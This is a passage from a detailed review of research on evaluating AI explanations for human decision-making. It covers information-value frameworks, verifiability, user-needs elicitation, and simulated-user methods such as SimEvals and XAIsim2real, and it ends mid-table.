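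Guo and colleagues confirmed both results and calculated how much the decisions could have improved. In the fake review task, heatmaps added 10 percentage points and similar reviews added 8. The unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information. The heatmaps and similar reviews contained roughly 40 to 50% of the theoretical value by themselves, and 26 to 39% of the complementary value.

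For beer and book reviews, the explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Taken alone, all but one had a complementary value of about zero. The exception, highlights for the predicted label on book reviews, added one point. People can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, so highlighting "delicious" doesn't show them anything they had missed. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations would have revealed this in advance.

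This account explains the failure convincingly, but the success less so. Lai and Tan also tested a placebo, a heatmap that highlighted words at random, and in the reanalysis it added 7 points. Random highlighting gives almost no information about whether a review is fake, so information can't explain most of that gain. A simpler explanation is that the highlighting made people trust the model more, which helps people who would otherwise guess at random, because the model is right 87% of the time. In Lai and Tan's data, people followed the prediction in 73.4% of cases with random highlighting and 78.7% with the real heatmap. The real heatmap's content may therefore account for only about 3 of its 10 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two gains overlap.

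### A prediction made in advance

Both reanalyses explain results that were already known. A stronger test would be to calculate the complementary value first and then check whether it predicts what people do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, with 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa.

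Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered numbers. One AI model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two models were almost equally accurate, but the first could improve participants' decisions more because it also used the two disguised facts.

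Participants guessed each price on their own, then revised their guess after seeing a prediction. Some saw no explanation, some saw ordinary SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlighting. The highlighting marked features that gave the prediction a lot of information missing from people's own guesses. The researchers had estimated this from an earlier group.

With the first model, the highlighted version reduced the average error by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88 points for ordinary SHAP and 5.96 with no explanation. So ordinary SHAP was no better than no explanation, while the highlighted version, which was designed around people's gaps, reduced the error by about one point more. With the second model, which had less to add, the highlighted version reduced the error by 5.31 points, below that model's average of 5.96 across all three conditions.

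These results support the idea that explanations help when they supply what people lack. But the researchers created that gap themselves by making two features unreadable, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In real work, it is much harder to know what people are missing.

People may not use helpful information even when they have it. Guo, Wu and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the task, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

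### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that so many explanations fail for a different reason: an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, checking it takes seconds. The check can only confirm the AI's answer, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another path.

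Fok and Weld point out that the same type of explanation can allow verification in one task and not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to verify the answer. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects isn't enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Most feature attributions have the same limitation, because they describe how the model reached its answer but don't show that the answer is right.

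To support the theory, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's predictions. They measured success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. It occurred in all five tasks with verifiable explanations but in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with predictions and confidence scores alone.

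Guo and colleagues reject the theory because, in their view, it treats an explanation as useful only if it directly reveals the state, and leaves out how people can combine an explanation with the prediction and everything else they know. For example, a statement of the model's accuracy that is the same for every patient cannot be used to verify any prediction, but it could still improve decisions by leading physicians to rely on their own knowledge when the model is poor.

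Some of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. Lai and Tan's heatmap raised accuracy by 10 points, which Guo and colleagues count as a reliable benefit. Fok and Weld list the same study as a failure because people with the heatmap scored 72.5%, below the 87% the model would have scored alone.

In the clinic example with $e=0.8$, explanation 1 improves a physician's decisions even though nobody can verify the disease before the biopsy, so an explanation can be useful without verification. But an AI that ordered the biopsies itself would also achieve 0.825, so this is not complementary performance. That requires the physician to contribute something. Suppose the physician knows the patient's family history, but the model doesn't use it. A list of the factors behind the prediction would show that family history is missing, and the physician could adjust the risk accordingly.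 The physician and the AI together could then do better than either would alone, even though nobody had verified the prediction.

Guo and colleagues are right in principle, but Fok and Weld's list contains no clear example of such a success. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, which makes the theory harder to refute. They accept one exception, when an explanation exposes an obvious mistake, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They consider this rare because an AI can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons and a right answer for bad ones.

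The maze fits both theories. An ideal agent would solve it at once and gain nothing from the drawn path, but people benefit greatly because checking a path is much quicker than finding one. Verification is an especially good way to help people use information in a file that they couldn't otherwise use, but it is possible only when the right evidence makes the answer certain. A loan officer, for example, can't check today whether an applicant will repay next year.

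### What researchers have to settle first

Small changes to the utilities can decide the result. In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues scored a biopsy as 0 if the patient had the disease and −100 if not, with −10 for no biopsy. Adding 100 and dividing by 100 turns these numbers into 1, 0 and 0.9, which is the clinic example with $e=0.9$. The complete file is then worth nothing. If the penalty for an unnecessary biopsy were −50 instead, $e$ would be 0.8 and the file would be worth something.

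Physicians may also disagree about the right value, or weigh a missed disease differently in a young patient and an old one. Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every possible threshold. If one signal is at least as good as another at all of them, physicians can rank the two without agreeing on the utilities. In the clinic, the complete file is at least as good as either explanation at every threshold, but neither explanation is at least as good as the other at every threshold. Guo and colleagues also suggest using a signal's lowest value across all thresholds as a cautious estimate. That would be too cautious for the clinic, where the lowest value is zero because no file could justify changing the decision at the extreme thresholds. Researchers would have to agree at least on a plausible range of thresholds.

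To use the framework, researchers must also be able to find out the true state. A biopsy can reveal disease only in patients who get the biopsy, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers can sometimes use a substitute, as Guo and colleagues did for the X-rays when they used two blood tests to decide who had heart dysfunction. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews so that every answer would be clearly right or wrong, but this also removed the cases where people might have wanted the most help. When an applicant contests a refusal as unfair, there may be no agreed fact to score the decision against.

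The most technical difficulty comes from rich inputs such as images and text. No two X-rays are identical, so each image in the data occurs with exactly one outcome. An ideal agent who learned from these data would appear to diagnose every patient with certainty, and the ceiling would be perfect accuracy on any task. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and treating each group as a single signal. They try many numbers of groups and keep the most informative grouping that performs nearly as well on new data as on the data used to build it, typically within 0.01.

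The result is an upper limit for someone who sees only the group. Someone who sees the actual X-ray may notice a detail that the grouping discarded and exceed that limit. Guo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to show participants the grouped inputs too, although it is unclear how a radiologist could use a composite of fifty different chest X-rays. Participants in the two older studies read the original reviews, so a careful reader could have exceeded the limits estimated for those studies.

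## Which candidate explanations are worth testing on people?

A user study can compare only a few explanations, because each one needs its own participants or a share of their time. Researchers therefore have to shorten the list first, from dozens of methods, most with adjustable settings. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) observed that many researchers simply pick the best-known methods. A common way to choose more carefully is to ask people what they want.

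### Asking people what they want to know

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) frames what users might want explained as questions, and sorts those that existing methods could answer into nine types. For example, a feature attribution can show why the model made a prediction, a counterfactual explanation can show what would have to change to get a different one, and a rule can show what could change without affecting the prediction. Other types of question cover the model's overall logic, its accuracy and its training data.

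To find gaps in the list, they interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and collected 170 questions that users of those products might ask. The list already covered 124 of them. The designers also described what users did with the answers. In one supply-chain tool, users wanted to know why the model expected a delivery to be late, because the reason determined what they could do about it. They couldn't do anything about bad weather, for example, but they could sometimes fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

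The designers were speaking for their users. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The interviewers found it useful to ask why someone would want a question answered and what a good answer would look like. Two people can both ask "Why did the model reject this application?" when one wants to appeal and the other wants to apply again.

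In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) instead watched twelve art historians think aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image tool. They compared what the historians wondered about with the question list and found 11 needs that the list had missed. For example, the historians wanted to know which museum a painting came from, what a button did and who had built the tool, none of which can be learned from a feature attribution.

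A question list can show that people need something other than an explanation of the model, and it can point to a suitable type of explanation. It is less useful for choosing a method within that type. For example, LIME and SHAP are both ways to answer "Why this prediction?", and the list gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Asking which properties matter

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd-workers who owned financial assets to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 properties of an explanation were for several uses. The table gives the combined averages for four of the properties. Completeness here means that the explanation covers everything the model uses, or applies to many predictions.

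| Property | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Robustness | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |

What people wanted changed with the use. They rated completeness almost a full point higher for auditing than for making a decision, which fits the idea that a compliance officer wants every detail. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly across lending, hiring, investment, medicine and criminal justice, but with only about seven experts per field, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

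Experts' ratings did not always match what users wanted. When the purpose was to adjust how a system works, experts gave explanations tailored to the individual an average rating of 2.94, while crowd-workers gave them 4.09.

In ratings like these, people can call a property important without giving up any other, and faithfulness scored above 4 for every use. A researcher choosing between a complete explanation and one that is easy to understand needs to know how much of one property people would give up for the other. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to score each method for each use, but they also warn that people's opinions may not match their behavior.

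*From Facts to Foils* (2025) also found that preferences depend on the purpose. It compared causal and counterfactual explanations of smart environments, and neither was a strong overall favourite. People preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation.

### When people like an explanation that doesn't help

An explanation that people want may still fail to improve their decisions. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked students to rate explanations on a seven-point scale and to predict how the model would respond to altered inputs. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for census data was almost the same, so the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations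 would help.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with explanations they could act on, even though they performed much better with the actionable ones. Their satisfaction depended more on how well they had done than on which explanation they had seen. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people were most satisfied with rules, but counterfactual explanations may have improved their performance more.

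But people sometimes perform better with the explanations they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants preferred explanations in ordinary language to highlighted features, and also performed better with them. They liked decision trees least, yet made the fewest consecutive mistakes with them. It is therefore reasonable to include popular explanations in a user study, without ruling out others just because people dislike them.

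### How SimEvals works

Chen and colleagues proposed testing explanations first on simulated users, programs that take the place of study participants. Their four-step method, SimEvals, tests whether a machine learning model can do the participants' task using the information each explanation provides.

1. **Define the correct answer.** The researcher chooses a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a function that gives the correct answer $u$ to each question. If the question is whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, the function returns yes or no.
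2. **Build the observations.** Each observation contains exactly what a participant would see. This might be the case $x$, the prediction $f(x)$ and the explanation $E(x,f)$, all converted to numbers. A feature attribution for ten features becomes ten extra numbers.
3. **Train one simulated user for each type of explanation.** Each one learns to predict $u$ from its observations. Another learns without any explanation, as a baseline.
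4. **Compare their accuracy on new observations.** If the simulated user with LIME gets many more answers right than the one with SHAP, LIME is the better candidate for a study with people.

Earlier simulations often used handwritten rules, such as always changing the feature with the largest attribution. With SimEvals, researchers don't need to know how to read an explanation, because the simulated user learns this from the examples.

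With enough training, a simulated user resembles the ideal agent in Guo and colleagues' framework, who uses all the information in a signal. That agent gains nothing from an explanation computed from a case and a prediction it already has. An explanation can still add information in two of the three tasks that Chen and colleagues chose, because the questions are about how a model behaves or was trained, and each involves a different model. The simulated user can't learn everything about a new model from the case and the prediction.

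*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) places SimEvals between formal scores and user studies. SimEvals cost less than recruiting participants and, unlike a general faithfulness score, use the question that participants would have to answer.

### Predicting the model's output

Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results from 32 students. The students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again.

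In one version, the model used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues compared these figures:

| Explanation | Simulated users (1,000 training examples) | Students |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Rules (anchors) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The students' figures combine forward simulation with what-if questions about altered inputs. For forward simulation alone, with film reviews and census data combined, Hase and Bansal found that LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points from a baseline of 69.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. The other four methods they tested did no better.

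Another difference is that the simulated users had explanations for the cases they were predicting and the students did not. The LIME explanations included LIME's own estimate of the model's output, which nearly reveals the answer. When Chen and colleagues provided only LIME's weights, the simulated user did worse with LIME than with rules after 16, 32 or 100 training examples, and better only after 1,000.

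### Two tasks with opposite winners

For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues ran their own studies, each with 80 crowd-workers divided into four groups of 20. Each group saw one type of explanation or none. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

In one task, a form of counterfactual simulation, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether making it longer would raise the model's predicted price.

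In the other task, participants had to say whether an income model had learned from faulty data. In the faulty data, the average age, 38, had replaced the real ages of some high earners. Chen and colleagues took this error from a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 4 of 11 data scientists noticed it.

They tested LIME, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so those contributions can serve as its explanation. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either task.

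| Explanation | Furniture: simulated users | Furniture: people | Faulty data: simulated users | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For both the simulated users and the people, LIME was best for the furniture question, and SHAP and GAM were best for finding the faulty data. Among the people, the difference between LIME and SHAP was statistically significant on both tasks, though the evidence was much stronger for furniture (p = 0.002) than for faulty data (p = 0.04).

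The averages hide large differences between participants. Many people learned to use LIME for the furniture question, but others never did, and the 95% confidence interval for the LIME group runs from 57% to 82%. The score with SHAP was low but not significantly different from the score with no explanation, so it does not show that SHAP misled people.

Chen and colleagues also used the simulations to decide how many explanations to show participants at once. The simulated user detected the faulty ages in the census data 63.2% of the time when given SHAP values for one person, 84% with ten people, and 100% with 1,000. They therefore showed participants plots of 1,000 explanations.

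Another data error, in which two features contained the same information, was tested only on simulated users. When the error was most severe, their accuracy was 99.7% with SHAP and close to chance with LIME, and it varied widely between runs with GAM. If people responded the same way, GAM would be a good choice for finding one data error but unreliable for finding another.

### Why the order reverses

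As with the debt payments earlier, SHAP compares a case with the average, but the furniture question depends on the slope. Each furniture item had its own price formula, in which the price either rose and then fell with length or fell and then rose. Suppose the price peaks at a length of 12 and drops by the square of the distance from 12. Items with lengths of 10 and 14 then both cost 4 less than they would at the peak.

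SHAP therefore gives both items the same value for length. But a slight increase in length would raise the cost of the item with length 10 and lower the cost of the one with length 14. LIME's weight for length approximates the slope, which is +4 at 10 and −4 at 14. Participants could see the item's length but not where the peak was, so they could learn almost nothing from SHAP about whether a longer item would cost more or less.

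People need a different kind of information to spot the faulty ages. The error gave many high earners an age of exactly 38, so the model probably learned to predict higher incomes at that age. A plot of SHAP values against age can show this as a sudden jump. LIME is likely to smooth the jump away because its altered copies of a case have different ages.

LIME does not perform best in every what-if test. In Hase and Bansal's study, only a method that showed the model's closest prototype, or typical example, significantly improved counterfactual simulation. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points, while LIME's gain of 5.3 points could be due to chance. Nofshin and colleagues cite these conflicting results to argue that researchers should simulate properties of explanations instead of methods, because SimEvals doesn't show why LIME did well.

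The likely reason is that the participants were asked different kinds of questions. In the furniture task, only one feature changes, and the participant says whether the price rises or falls, which is what a slope describes. Hase and Bansal changed up to three facts in a census record or several words in a film review, and asked whether the model would change its classification. Some of those changes were large, and a slope measured near the original case may not hold that far away. Researchers would call both tasks counterfactual simulation, so even that term can be too broad to identify the best explanation.

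Chen and colleagues expected LIME to beat SHAP on the furniture question because earlier work had criticised SHAP on this point. Their result shows that simulated users can detect a difference that researchers already understand. Screening would be more valuable for a real decision where nobody knows which explanation will help.

### A check against fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on such a decision. They compared it with a 2022 study in which professional fraud analysts reviewed online payments and did no better with explanations than with the model's score alone. They trained each simulated user on 1,000 transactions and tested it on 500 others. They measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

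| Information besides the transaction | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |

TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and TreeInterpreter is another feature attribution method for such models. None of the explanations was significantly better than the score alone for either the simulated users or the analysts. Martin and colleagues concluded that the original researchers could have learned from a simulation that they should look for better candidates.

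This is weak support for the method. Small samples often fail to show real differences, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had limited statistical power. Taking the averages at face value, the simulated users did best with TreeInterpreter, but the analysts did best with no explanation.

The simulated users were also no better than the fraud model's own score at predicting what an analyst would decide about a particular transaction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the simulated users got 0.68 to 0.73, and the fraud model's score got 0.70 to 0.73.

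There is also a theoretical reason to expect explanations not to help in the simulation. The simulated users had the score and all 112 facts about each transaction, and the explanations all described the same fraud model. An ideal agent with that information would learn nothing from any explanation of the score, so the better the simulated users were trained, the less any explanation could have helped them. A human analyst might still want help with 112 facts.

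Martin and colleagues also hid the transaction from the simulated users, leaving them only the score and the explanation. Lost revenue barely changed with TreeInterpreter, rising from 7.1% to 7.2%, but with LIME it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. The explanations therefore differed in how much information they contained by themselves. Martin and colleagues suggested that analysts might save time by reading only the explanation, but they did not test this with analysts.

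### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user can process a thousand numbers without getting tired or confused, but people in Chen and colleagues' pilot studies struggled with the what-if question when an item had three or more features. The final version therefore had only two. People may not foresee this problem when researchers ask them what they want. In Liao and colleagues' 2022 survey, experts and crowd-workers rated compactness (giving only necessary information) at 3.09 for making a decision, the lowest of the 12 properties.

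The wording of the instructions also matters. The pilot instructions defined a positive importance score as meaning that a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which is the mistake that SHAP encourages. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition so that people would learn from the feedback instead. The simulated users read no instructions, so the change could not have affected their results. Most people who receive an explanation of a loan decision don't get 15 practice questions with feedback, and may well keep their first interpretation.

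Simulated users don't share human biases either. They learn from the correct answers how much weight to give a prediction, whereas people often follow the AI when it is wrong. Simulated users can also perform well with false explanations. If someone reversed every plus and minus sign in a feature attribution, a simulated user would learn to read the signs the other way round and do just as well, but a person would draw the wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check separately that each candidate is faithful and robust. Simulated users may also ignore an explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines in simulations that use language models.

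A simulation can underestimate how much an explanation helps people with prior knowledge. Participants in the furniture study were told to ignore what they knew about prices, but fraud analysts rely on their experience, and an explanation can help them compare that experience with the model's reasons. A simulated user without that experience doesn't get this benefit.

The opposite problem arises when the simulated user can already do the task. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, a simple model did far better than unaided people. A simulated user trained on the same reviews would probably do about as well as that model, so a heatmap of influential words would help it little. A researcher might then leave the heatmap out of the user study, even though Lai and Tan's participants did better with it than with the prediction alone.

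## Which properties does an explanation need for a given task?

LIME beat SHAP on the furniture question, but that result is little help to a bank choosing an explanation for its credit model, because LIME's properties depend on its settings and on the model it explains. Its explanations can be short or long, depending on whether it is set to report two features or twenty. If the model is linear, LIME's weights are right everywhere and the same for every applicant, but if the model is curved, the weights have to change from one applicant to the next or be wrong for some of them. A study in which LIME wins has therefore tested one combination of length, accuracy and consistency across cases on one model, and readers can't tell from the result which of these properties helped.

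In a poster at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Nofshin and colleagues proposed testing the properties of explanations separately. In their method, XAIsim2real, researchers build explanations to be faithful, sparse or robust and give them to a simulated user, much as in SimEvals. They then run a study with people on only the comparisons that made a difference in the simulation.

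### Three properties as formulas

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ a case with $D$ features. The explanation $E(f,x)$ is a list of $D$ weights, one per feature. Sparsity is the number of weights that aren't zero:

$$\text{sparsity}(E)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathbb{I}\{E(f,x)_d\neq 0\}.$$

For faithfulness, Nofshin and colleagues measure the opposite, infidelity. A reader could use the weights to predict the model's output for a nearby case $x'$, by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Call that prediction $g(x',E)$. Infidelity is the average error $L$ of such predictions:

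$$\text{infidelity}(E,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'|x)}\big[L\big(f(x'),\,g(x',E(f,x))\big)\big].$$

The distribution $p$ determines which nearby cases count. Robustness compares the explanation with the explanations for all cases within a distance $r$:

$$\text{instability}(E,f,x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le r}\frac{\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

This is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the case. An explanation that is the same for everyone scores zero. Lower scores are better in all three formulas.

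To build an explanation with a chosen property, Nofshin and colleagues look for the weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ for $N$ cases that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\text{infidelity}(w_n)+\text{penalty}(w_n)\big].$$

The penalty can be the sparsity score, the instability score, both or neither, which gives four types of explanation. Every version includes infidelity, because a sparse or robust explanation is useless if it has nothing to do with the model. In practice, the researchers fixed the property first and then made the explanation as faithful as they could. A sparse explanation keeps exactly two weights, usually the two largest from the faithful explanation. A robust explanation uses one set of weights for every case, chosen to match the model as closely as possible.

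### A trend with a wiggle

Nofshin and colleagues designed one function so that faithfulness and robustness would conflict. It adds up a straight line and a ripple for each feature:

$$f(x)=\sum_{d}\big[5\sin(20x_d)+w_dx_d\big].$$

For a feature with $w_d=20$, the output rises by 20 per unit of the feature over a long distance. But a ripple that repeats about every 0.3 units makes the slope at any point $100\cos(20x_d)+20$, which ranges from −80 to +120. The slope has the opposite sign to the trend at about 44% of points.

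For one question in their later study with people, participants had to say whether a patient's risk score would go up or down when the patient's core temperature started at 4.04 and fell by 15.

| Core temperature at the start | Local slope | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4.04 | +84 | +20 |
| 4.24 | −80 | +20 |

The fall lowers the trend part of the score by 300, and the ripple can change that by 10 at most, so the score goes down in both cases. A reader who uses the robust explanation, +20, predicts both correctly. The faithful explanation changes from +84 to −80 between two nearly identical patients, and a reader who relies on the −80 will wrongly predict that the risk goes up.

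Nofshin and colleagues measured an infidelity of 3.3 and an instability of 272 for the faithful explanations of this function, and an infidelity of 23.7 and an instability of zero for the robust ones. No set of weights could have made both infidelity and instability low.

The −80 is still correct for a very small change. If the temperature rose from 4.24 by only a hundredth of a unit, the risk would fall. As in the furniture study, a slope is the right thing to show for a small change, but the change here is many times longer than the ripple.

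The example also shows that which explanation counts as faithful depends on the formula. If the distribution $p$ covered a wide enough neighbourhood, the faithful explanation would be the trend instead of the local slope.

### A simulated user with two questions

Nofshin and colleagues combined three tasks, three functions and two simulated users into 18 conditions. In the forbidden-feature task, the user, like the bank's compliance officer, has to say whether the model used a feature it wasn't allowed to use. In the what-if task, the user has to say whether a given change would raise or lower the output. The third task is forward simulation.

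Besides trend plus wiggle, the other two functions are sparse and wiggle. The sparse function compares one measurement with a threshold, and another measurement determines which measurement it compares. The wiggle function applies weights to ten measurements. These weights change abruptly between four regions, and many are small, such as 0.1 or 0.05.

The simulated user is a decision tree of depth two, which applies two yes-or-no tests to its input before giving an answer. It learns from only 10 examples, about as many as a person would study in one sitting, and its input numbers are rounded to one significant figure. The input also includes the weighted sum of the features, since a person could work that out. A second version simulates limited attention by including only the two largest weights in the sum.

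A forward simulation question from the user study shows the effect of that limit. The features are measurements of an alien, which is healthy if their weighted sum is above zero.

| Measurement | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 | −11.7 |
| Glow | 40 | −1 | −40 |
| Antenna length | 20 | 0.6 | +12 |
| Hearing | 100 | 0.5 | +50 |

The full sum is 10.3, so the alien is healthy. A user with limited attention counts only glow and antenna length, gets −28, and wrongly concludes the alien is sick. A sparse explanation that listed only glow and hearing would give 10, so even this user would answer correctly.

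The weights for core temperature and antenna length nearly cancel out, and they appear to be padding. For the sparse function, the shortest explanation is also perfectly faithful. To make a longer one for comparison, Nofshin and colleagues gave weights to features that had no influence, choosing them so that the overall answer stayed about the same. This comparison tests whether irrelevant features harm a hurried reader. A bank whose model uses seventeen features has a harder choice, because a short explanation would have to leave out features that matter.

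The June 2024 version of the paper gives the accuracy of the simulated users on two of the tasks:

| Task and function | Attention | Faithful | Sparse | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, sparse function | Full | 92% | 88% | 67% |
| Forward simulation, sparse function | Limited | 69% | 88% | 67% |
| Forward simulation, wiggle | Full | 99% | 51% | 54% |
| Forward simulation, wiggle | Limited | 51% | 51% | 54% |
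| Forbidden feature, wiggle | Limited | 94% | 53% | 56% |
| Forbidden feature, sparse function | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best property depends on the model as well as the task. In forward simulation, a sparse explanation helps a user with limited attention when the model is simple, but it is useless when the model depends on ten measurements at once. For finding a forbidden feature, faithfulness is essential on the wiggle function but makes no difference on the sparse one. On the what-if task, which the September 2024 version added, robust explanations were best for the trend-plus-wiggle function.

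In 8 of the 18 conditions, no type of explanation was clearly better than another. Nofshin and colleagues consider this useful to know before running a study, because there is then no need to choose between types. When they replaced the tree with a small neural network, the ranking of the explanations stayed mostly the same.

### Treating aliens

For their user study, Nofshin and colleagues chose four of the ten conditions that had shown a difference. Participants acted as medical staff treating aliens, whose bodies nobody has prior knowledge of. The instructions attributed the explanation to an "alien researcher" and never mentioned AI, because people might differ in how much they trusted it. In the forbidden-feature task, for instance, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used an alien's glow in a diagnosis, which a new law prohibited.

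The researchers recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one of the four types of explanation, studied 10 solved examples, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 questions. The four conditions and four types of explanation made 16 groups, with a median size of 10 people.

| Task | Best in the simulation | Sensible strategies people described |
|---|---|---|
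| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Check whether the weight for glow is zero (9 people) |
| What-if | Robust | Combine the direction of the change with the sign of the weight (8) |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Multiply, add and compare with a threshold (15); check whether measurements with negative weights exceed 50 (4) |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | Included in the row above |

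The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Among all participants, 7 of these differences were statistically significant and none was reversed. Nofshin and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and make a correct prediction easier to confirm.

All seven confirmed differences were among the twelve that the simulation had predicted for the three conditions without time pressure. The result under time pressure is unclear because the paper's text and results table conflict. The text reports that people did better with sparse explanations than with faithful ones (p < 0.01), but the table marks all five predicted differences as non-significant among all participants. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that hurried people need shorter explanations rests mainly on the simulation.

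Nofshin and colleagues confirmed 13 of the 17 differences when they looked only at the better-scoring half of participants. They observed that people tended either to work out how to use the explanation or not to, and the better half presumably contains more of those who did. But selecting by score can hide the harm an explanation does. Suppose one explanation helps all ten people in a group, while another helps five and confuses five. If researchers keep only the better half of each group, the two explanations look equally good. The selection also leaves an average of about five people per group. The 7 differences confirmed among all participants are the better guide to what happens when a bank sends an explanation to everyone, though the 13 may be a fair guide to what it can do for someone who understands it.

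The written strategies help explain the results. At most 36 of the 156 people described a sensible use of the explanation, and such strategies were more common when the explanation had the helpful property. On the forbidden-feature task, one participant with a sparse explanation complained that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". Sparsity caused this problem by dropping the small weight that would have shown that the doctor used glow. Other people misunderstood the task and checked whether glow had the smallest weight, when any nonzero weight meant that the doctor had used it.

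On the what-if task, the strategies people used make the reason for the result unclear. Several people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out from the solved examples which measurements raised the risk. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which lets people concentrate on the patients. If so, people might have done as well with no explanation. The study didn't test this, because every group received an explanation.

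The choice of questions also limits what the scores mean. For each task, the researchers picked 10 questions on which the simulated user had done equally well with every type of explanation, 10 that it had answered correctly with the best type, and 10 that it had got wrong even with the best type. They included the ties and the last ten in case people differed from the simulation. This is more even-handed than picking only questions that favour the prediction, but people's accuracy on this mixture doesn't estimate their accuracy on ordinary cases. The researchers also didn't test people in the eight conditions where the simulation found no difference, so the study could not have detected whether simulated users sometimes miss an explanation that would have helped people.

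The hardest problem in using the method is that Nofshin and colleagues knew the formula of every function they explained, so they could read off the faithful weights. For an unknown or very complex model, they tried generating weights at random and keeping those that scored best on each property, but the resulting explanations were all about equally faithful and robust. A bank could still run ordinary LIME and SHAP explanations through the same simulation, but it would again not know why one of them worked best.

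### Is a shorter explanation easier to use?

Other researchers had varied properties one at a time, mostly to learn what makes an explanation hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules by hand, so every explanation was completely accurate, and varied only how complicated the rules were. Participants used the rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, to check a recommendation, or to say whether changing a fact would affect it.

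| What varied | Range | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|---|
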